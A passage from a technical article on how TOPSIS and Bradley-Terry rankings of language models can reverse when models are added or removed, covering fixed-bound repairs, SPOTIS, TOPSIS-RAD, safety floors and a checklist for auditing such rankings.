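| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.528 | 0.468 | 0.876 | 0.817 | 0.533 | 0.472 |
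| Llama 4 Scout | 0.521 | 0.023 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.497 | 17.082 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

With vector normalisation, removing any one model leaves the order of the other five unchanged. With min-max normalisation, the order changes only when DeepSeek is removed, which reverses three of the ten remaining pairs. Mistral drops from third place to last, behind both Llama models, and Llama 4 Scout overtakes Llama 3.3.

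DeepSeek is last on both criteria, and its emissions are so high that Mistral's are small by comparison. Without DeepSeek, Mistral has the highest emissions and sets the anti-ideal point for carbon. Under vector normalisation, Mistral's closeness also falls, from 0.790 to 0.063, but its rank doesn't change because it was already fifth, the lowest place once DeepSeek is removed.

Under vector normalisation, removing both DeepSeek and Mistral reverses the order of Claude Sonnet and Llama 4 Scout. Sonnet's closeness falls to 0.241, below Scout's 0.817. Their quality scores are unchanged at 0.723 for Sonnet and 0.521 for Scout, but Sonnet now has the second-highest emissions in the table. An evaluator who left out the two highest emitters as obviously unsuitable would therefore get a different second choice.

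These reversals depend on extreme differences in one column, where one model emits almost 800 times as much as another. Judges' scores from 1 to 10 cannot differ that much, but costs, response times and emissions often do, and evaluators may want to combine these with the scores.

### Leaderboards built from pairwise votes

Many well-known rankings of language models, including Chatbot Arena's, use pairwise votes instead of score tables. The votes are turned into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one language model beating another depends on the difference between their strengths. Adding or removing a language model can change these rankings too.

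In a Bradley–Terry ranking, as in TOPSIS, a weak third model can change which of two stronger models ranks first. Suppose voters compare each pair of three models 100 times. Q beats P by 52 votes to 48, P beats R by 90 to 10, and Q beats R by 70 to 30. When every pair has the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the total number of wins. P has 138 and Q has 122, so P ranks first. Without R, Q ranks first.

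Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, trace this weakness to the Borda count, a voting method that scores candidates by how many others they beat. They used more than 100,000 votes on 55 models to compare each model's rank with and without a family of models from another developer or product, without counting the family's own places in either ranking. Including a family could move another model by one to four places. For 42% of models, the presence of a single other model raised their rank by at least one place.

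Removing a model also removes its votes, so some of this movement is noise. To check, Fleisig and colleagues removed the same number of votes at random. For 38% of models, including or excluding a particular model gave a larger boost than random removal did.

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) looked for a worst case by removing the model they estimated had the most influence on each ranking, along with all its votes. On about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models, this moved 28 models, one of them by ten places, and changed five places in the top ten. The rank correlation they report implies that about 29 of the 1,953 pairs of remaining models changed order. On a related set of comparisons with LLM judges, 25 models moved, by up to five places. On MT-Bench, a smaller set of comparisons, no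 model moved, even though the removed model had taken part in 30% of them.

Switching from TOPSIS to pairwise votes would therefore not stop the ranking from depending on which models are included. Removing a model can change the order of the others in a Bradley–Terry ranking because the removed votes were evidence about them, whereas in TOPSIS the order can change even though every remaining score stays the same. The published figures cannot show which method is more stable, because nobody has run the same removal test on both.

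## Repairs and what they cost

Other models affect a TOPSIS ranking through the normalisation divisors and the reference points, so a complete repair has to make both independent of the scores in the table. This is easy with judges' scores because the scale has a known minimum and maximum. The evaluator can use these limits to normalise the scores and set the reference points.

### Fixed bounds

Let $l_j$ and $u_j$ be the lowest and highest possible scores on criterion $j$. Fixed-bound normalisation, with weights, gives

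$$v_{ij}=w_j\,\frac{s_{ij}-l_j}{u_j-l_j}.$$

The top of the scale becomes $w_j$ and the bottom becomes 0, so these are the coordinates of the ideal and anti-ideal points. The distances are

$$D_i^{+}=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\Big(\frac{u_j-s_{ij}}{u_j-l_j}\Big)^2},\qquad D_i^{-}=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\Big(\frac{s_{ij}-l_j}{u_j-l_j}\Big)^2}.$$

In these formulas, model $i$'s closeness depends only on its own scores, the weights and the bounds. Adding, removing or copying a third model changes none of these for P or Q, so it cannot reverse their order. A model that dominates another still ranks above it, because no score can lie outside the reference points.

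In the worked example, A scores 9 for accuracy and 6 for clarity on a scale from 1 to 10. Its distance in scale points is $\sqrt{1^2+4^2}=4.12$ from the ideal point and $\sqrt{8^2+5^2}=9.43$ from the anti-ideal point, so its closeness is 0.696. B (7 and 8) has distances of 3.61 and 9.22 and a closeness of 0.719. B ranks first whether or not C (5 and 6) is in the table. C's closeness is 0.500 instead of 0, which better describes a model with middling scores.

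Fixed reference points also remove the bias that comes from taking the luckiest and unluckiest averages in each column.

The proof assumes that the scores and weights don't depend on the other models either. Entropy and CRITIC weights break this assumption, as do judge weights estimated from the models being ranked. Mahalanobis distance breaks it too, if the covariance matrix comes from the same table. A judge that sees several models' answers in one prompt may also change its scores when the evaluator adds another answer.

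### How the repair developed

In *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, Shyur and Shih (2024) sort the proposed repairs by the step of the calculation each one changes. Most repairs change the normalisation, the reference points or both.

Kong, in *Rank Reversal and Rank Preservation in TOPSIS* (2011), based the repair on the decision maker's preferences. According to Costa and colleagues, Kong fixed the reference points and replaced vector normalisation with min-max normalisation between fixed values. The second change is necessary because vector normalisation can still cause rank reversal when the reference points are fixed. Suppose an evaluator fixes the reference points at scores of 10 and 1 but still divides each column by the square root of its sum of squares. With A, B and C in the table, B leads A by 0.722 to 0.687. Adding a model that scores 3 for accuracy and 9 for clarity puts A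 ahead by 0.716 to 0.711. The new model adds 81 to the sum of squares for clarity but only 9 to the sum for accuracy, so a clarity point shrinks more than an accuracy point, which favours A, the more accurate model.

Fixing only the normalisation doesn't prevent rank reversal either. Even when one accuracy point was always worth one clarity point, adding C put A ahead of B because C moved the anti-ideal point.

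García-Cascales and Lamata reached a similar solution with a different method. As Costa and colleagues describe it, the method adds two imaginary options to the table, one with the best possible score on every criterion and one with the worst, and divides each column by its maximum. The imaginary options keep the divisors and reference points fixed, as long as no real option scores outside their range.

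R-TOPSIS, which de Farias Aires and Ferreira published in 2019, takes the bounds as an explicit input. *A New Multi-Criteria Approach for Sustainable Material Selection Problem* (Aires and Ferreira, 2022) describes this input as a domain, the range of values each criterion could take. The evaluator can divide scores by the top of the domain or apply min-max normalisation across it. Both options give the same ranking if every criterion has the same scale and the weights are unchanged. The rankings can differ if one criterion runs from 1 to 5 and another from 0 to 100. Dividing by the maximum rescales the first criterion to run from 0.2 to 1, so it has a fifth less influence than under min-max normalisation.

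The published formulas give the wrong anti-ideal point for min-max normalisation. They put it at $w_j l_j/u_j$, which is correct for division by the maximum, but min-max turns the lowest score into 0, so the anti-ideal point should also be at 0. Under the published formulas, on a scale from 1 to 10, a model scoring 1.9 on every criterion would sit exactly on the anti-ideal point and have a closeness of 0, while a model scoring 1 on every criterion would get 0.091 and rank higher despite its lower scores. *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (Anagnostopoulou, Sotiropoulos and Tserpes, 2024) prints the same formulas.

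Aires and Ferreira report that R-TOPSIS produced no reversals in 4,800 simulated problems. They also compared it with standard TOPSIS on 13 published problems about choosing materials. Standard TOPSIS produced reversals in the vast majority of these, and R-TOPSIS produced none. In another example, adding a seventh material to a set of six for laser sintering moved the third-placed material to first under standard TOPSIS. The proof is better evidence than the simulations because a simulation can miss a rare reversal. Shyur and Shih make this criticism of an earlier method for choosing mobile networks, which produced no reversals in its own simulation under two normalisations but does not prevent them.

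Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues, in *The SPOTIS Rank Reversal Free Method for Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Support*, also fix the bounds, but they drop the anti-ideal point and the squaring. SPOTIS scores each option by its weighted average distance from an ideal value $s_j^{*}$:

$$d_i=\sum_j w_j\,\frac{|s_{ij}-s_j^{*}|}{u_j-l_j}.$$

The option with the smallest $d_i$ ranks first. If the ideal value is the top of the scale and the weights add up to 1, $d_i$ is 1 minus the weighted average of the normalised scores. SPOTIS then produces the same ranking as a weighted average, and A and B tie. SPOTIS differs from a weighted average when the ideal value lies inside the range. Such an ideal could suit a criterion like answer length, where both extremes are bad.

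### The choice of bounds

Fixed bounds replace one influence on the ranking with another, the evaluator's choice of bounds. Shih and colleagues object that SPOTIS results may depend heavily on this choice, which users may lack the expertise to make. Dezert and colleagues know of no general rule for choosing bounds. They suggest asking experts and then testing how far the bounds can move before the ranking changes.

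Their example, which compares four cars and gives price the largest weight, shows why the test is useful. Standard TOPSIS ranks an Opel first, although it is the most expensive, uses the most fuel and emits the most carbon dioxide. The prices differ by only about 3%, so vector normalisation leaves price with little influence, while the Opel's boot is about 50% larger than the smallest one. With price bounds of €14,000 and €16,000, SPOTIS ranks a Toyota first and the Opel last. Widening the bounds to €10,000 and €20,000 would keep the Toyota first but move the Opel up to third.

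An evaluator may have good reasons not to use the full range of a judge's scale as the bounds. Suppose an accuracy score below 3 means that an answer is useless, so the evaluator sets the lower bound for accuracy at 3 and leaves clarity at 1. A now ranks first, by 0.686 to 0.667. It takes the lead once the lower bound for accuracy rises above about 2.2. The evaluator should therefore choose the bounds before seeing the scores, because someone who has seen them could pick bounds that make a particular model win.

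Criteria with compressed scores also still have little influence under fixed bounds. In the earlier example with ten models, safety scores were all 8 or 9, while accuracy scores were 4 or 8. On a fixed scale from 1 to 10, the safety gap contributes one sixteenth as much to a squared distance as the accuracy gap, up from one twenty-ninth under vector normalisation. Safety still has much less influence than its equal weight suggests. The weight now refers to the difference between a 1 and a 10, and the scores in the table don't span that range. Bounds of 7 and 10 would give safety more influence, but they would also triple the judges' errors in the normalised safety scores.

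Bounds are harder to set for criteria without natural limits. Costa and colleagues ask whether an evaluator should discard a new option that falls outside the bounds or move the bounds and risk a rank reversal. *Ingenious Solution for the Rank Reversal Problem of TOPSIS Method* uses the highest and lowest values on record as bounds, but the same problem arises whenever a new option breaks a record.

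In fixed-bound TOPSIS, the upper limit set for carbon emissions can change which of two models ranks higher. In the supply-chain data from Yu and colleagues, Mistral Large 3 had a quality score of 0.613 and emitted 3.427 g per task, while Llama 3.3 scored 0.528 and emitted 0.468 g. With quality bounds of 0 and 1, equal weights and an emissions limit of 20 g, Mistral leads by 0.709 to 0.701. With a limit of 5 g, Llama leads by 0.686 to 0.467. Adding a third model cannot reverse either result, but the evaluator still has to justify the limit.

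Changes in the judges also remain a problem. Suppose an evaluator scores B in March and A in June, after the provider has updated the judge. If the new version scores both criteria more than a quarter of a point higher, A overtakes B. Fixed bounds cannot reveal this because they give a 9 the same normalised value whichever version of the judge awarded it. Scoring every model again with the same version of the judge avoids the problem, and rescoring a small set of saved answers would at least reveal it. Halo and errors that all the judges share also remain, because they are in the scores before the calculation starts.

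### Minimum and desired scores

Costa and colleagues' own method, TOPSIS-RAD, gives the bounds a practical meaning. For each criterion, the decision maker sets a floor $f_j$, the minimum acceptable score, and a cap $c_j$, the desired score. The method excludes any option that falls below a floor and treats scores above a cap as equal to it. It then normalises the remaining scores as

$$r_{ij}=\frac{\min(s_{ij},c_j)-f_j}{c_j-f_j},$$

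and puts the reference points at the floors and caps. In Costa and colleagues' example, adding the eleventh option that reshuffled ordinary min-max TOPSIS left the closeness of all the others unchanged.

The floor determines which options qualify, and it also sets the anti-ideal point and the range of the criterion. These two functions can conflict. One option in the example scores 90, 88, 47 and 118 on four criteria, each with a cap of 80. With floors of 58, 50, 5 and 41, it ranks second of ten. With a floor of 20 on every criterion, it ranks last of the nine that qualify. The lower floors make most other options' scores look better, while this option's 47 looks worse because the floor there has risen from 5 to 20. Costa and colleagues call this intended behaviour, but a decision maker who only wanted to relax three minimum requirements and tighten one might not expect it.

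The cap has a similar side effect. It is the ideal point even when it is well above every score, so raising it widens the criterion's range and reduces the criterion's influence. Setting it that high therefore does not return the method to standard TOPSIS, contrary to what Costa and colleagues write.

A minimum score is a natural way to handle safety, because TOPSIS otherwise lets strengths elsewhere make up for a dangerous weakness. Suppose judges score models for accuracy, clarity and safety, with equal weights. On a fixed scale from 1 to 10, a model with scores of 10, 10 and 4 ranks above one with 7 on every criterion, by 0.685 to 0.667. A safety floor of 6 excludes the first model. But if the evaluator also uses 6 as the lower bound for normalising safety, each safety point adds 2.25 times as much to the normalised score of the models that pass. Keeping 1 and 10 as the bounds avoids this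 change.

Caps are much less suitable for safety. A model that scores 10 on nine answers in ten and 1 on the other averages 9.1, so a cap of 9 ties it with a model that is always safe. The floor can also fail if it applies to an average, since a model that scores 10 on two thirds of its answers and 1 on the rest averages 7. A limit on the share of dangerous answers would be a better requirement. MoveBench, the fitness benchmark, comes closer to this by giving zero to any answer that at least two judges flag as unsafe.

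Any strict limit can also exclude a model because of a small measurement error. If a model's true safety score is 7.2 and its measured average has a standard error of 0.2, the average will fall below a floor of 7 about 16% of the time. With fixed bounds, wrongly excluding the model at least doesn't change the order of the others.

### Simpler methods

Several simpler methods can rank the same three models. The table gives their results with equal weights and a scale from 1 to 10.

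| Method | A | B | Result | Can a third model change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-bound TOPSIS | 0.696 | 0.719 | B first | No |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 7.5 | Tie | No |
| SPOTIS distance (lower is better) | 0.278 | 0.278 | Tie | No |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.75 | 1.5 | B first | Yes |
| Sum of reciprocal ranks | 1.4 | 1.5 | B first | Yes |
| Dominance | – | – | Undecided | No |

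The weighted average is the easiest to explain. A leads by 2 points on accuracy and B leads by 2 on clarity, so the model that leads on the more heavily weighted criterion wins. Fixed-bound TOPSIS puts A first only if accuracy has a weight of at least about 0.53, which is harder to justify to a reader. A weighted average also lets a high score on one criterion fully offset a low score on another, and it counts duplicate criteria more heavily than TOPSIS does.

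Some proposed repairs turn TOPSIS into a weighted average, though this isn't obvious. If city-block distance, which adds the gaps, replaces straight-line distance, each model's two distances add up to the distance between the reference points. Closeness then increases with the weighted average of the normalised scores. With fixed normalisation, this prevents reversals even if the reference points move, but only because their position no longer affects the order.

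An evaluator can avoid normalisation by ranking the models on each criterion and averaging the ranks. A harsh judge, a relabelled scale or one extreme score then makes no difference as long as the order on each criterion stays the same. But ranks depend on which models are present. With A, B and C in the table, B leads because A shares second place for clarity with C. Adding a model that scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, which A beats on both criteria, pushes B from second to third for accuracy. A then leads with an average rank of 1.75 to B's 2.

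Reciprocal ranks have the same weakness. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, use them to choose facts and questions for a test of document search. An LLM judges each quality criterion in a separate call, and each candidate's total is

$$\sum_j\frac{1}{\text{rank}_j}.$$

Cho and Lee prefer ranks because LLMs' confidence scores are not comparable across criteria. Using ranks is a reasonable way to choose good questions from a set of candidates, but it has an odd effect on a ranking of models. First place is worth twice as much as second, so a model that comes first on one criterion and last on another always beats a model that comes second on both. A tiny lead also counts as much as a large one.

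Reporting only dominance avoids every choice about weights, scales and reference points. The report would state that A and B are both better than C, without ranking A against B. Adding another model cannot change these results. Shih and colleagues recommend identifying the options that no other option dominates before interpreting a TOPSIS ranking. They cite a study of 50 Polish universities in which the top place depended on the weights.

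The main drawback of dominance is that it may leave most pairs of models undecided, especially when there are many weakly correlated criteria. Noise makes this worse, since a model that is clearly better on nine criteria loses its dominance if it trails by 0.01 on the tenth. An evaluator can ignore gaps smaller than a margin set in advance, but the results may then form a cycle. For the undecided pairs, reporting which weights favour each model may be more useful than forcing an order.

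### When balance matters

The main reason to choose fixed-bound TOPSIS over a weighted average is that it can favour balanced models. A scores 9 and 6 and B scores 7 and 8, so both average 7.5, but B is more balanced. When a model has the same score on both criteria, its closeness equals that score's position on the scale, so any closeness can be converted back to a score. A has the same closeness as a model scoring 7.26 on both criteria, and B has the same closeness as one scoring 7.47. TOPSIS therefore takes about 0.24 points off A's average for imbalance and 0.03 off B's.

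This adjustment makes sense when users need several qualities in the same answer. An accurate but unreadable medical explanation may be of little use, and making it more accurate won't help. The adjustment makes less sense if a company plans to use one model for calculations and another for writing, because a specialist's weakness matters less there. It is also a poor substitute for a minimum safety requirement, as the example of the model with a safety score of 4 showed.

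Below the middle of the range, the preference reverses in favour of uneven scores, because closeness there behaves like distance from the anti-ideal point, as Susmaga and colleagues explain. On a scale from 1 to 10, a model with scores of 8 and 1 has the same average as a model with 4.5 on both criteria, but it ranks higher because its closeness is 0.432 rather than 0.389.

Changing the evaluator's bounds or the judges' severity can move models across the middle of the range. If both lower bounds are 5, the middle is 7.5 and A and B tie at 0.500. If the bounds stay at 1 and 10 but every judge scores 3 points lower, A ranks first by 0.400 to 0.390. Such a uniform shift doesn't affect min-max normalisation with observed scores, so fixed bounds do worse here.

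An evaluator who always wants to reward balance can rank models only by their distance to the fixed ideal point. The model with scores of 4.5 is 7.8 scale points from the ideal, while the model with 8 and 1 is 9.2 away. This version also prevents rank reversal. Szczęch and Susmaga offer a family of TOPSIS methods in which the evaluator has to decide how much unevenness should affect the ranking, from its usual influence down to zero, where models are ranked by weighted average alone.

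### A practical audit

An evaluator can test a ranking without asking the judges for new scores if they have saved the scores for each model, criterion, judge and question.

| Check | What to do | What a change in order reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one model out | Remove each model in turn and rank the rest | Dependence on which models are included |
| Duplicate a model | Add a copy of each model in turn | Dependence on how many similar models are included |
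| Recode the scale | Subtract the lowest possible score from every score, and from any fixed bounds | Dependence on an arbitrary zero |
| Swap the normalisation | Compare vector, min-max and fixed-bound results, and try other plausible bounds | A trade-off set by the normalisation |
| Drop a judge | Remove each judge in turn and average the others' scores | Dependence on one judge |
| Merge correlated criteria | Average two overlapping criteria into one column, with the weight that one of them had | Double counting |
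| Resample items | Draw whole questions at random, with replacement, and keep all their scores together; repeat 1,000 times | A gap that may be due to the choice of questions |

Aires and Ferreira's test procedure adds two useful variations on the first check. One replaces a model with another that is worse on every criterion. The other splits the table in half, ranks each half and compares the results with the full ranking.

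The first four checks need only the score table, so they can be run on A, B and C. A starts ahead of B under vector normalisation. Removing C puts B first, and so does switching to min-max or fixed-bound normalisation. A stays ahead after adding one copy of any model or recoding the scale to run from 0 to 9.

With fixed-bound TOPSIS, the first three checks should never change the order. If they do, the code has a mistake, or something that should be fixed, such as the weights, still depends on the table. The other four checks can change the order under any method that combines scores, including a weighted average.

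The evaluator needs outside evidence, such as human ratings of a sample of the answers, to detect an error that all the judges make on every question, because dropping a judge or resampling questions cannot reveal it.

The published ranking should show which pairs changed places and in which check. For resampling, it should give the share of draws in which each model in a pair ranked above the other. If A ranks above B in 60% of the draws, listing them as first and second without that figure would hide how uncertain their order is.
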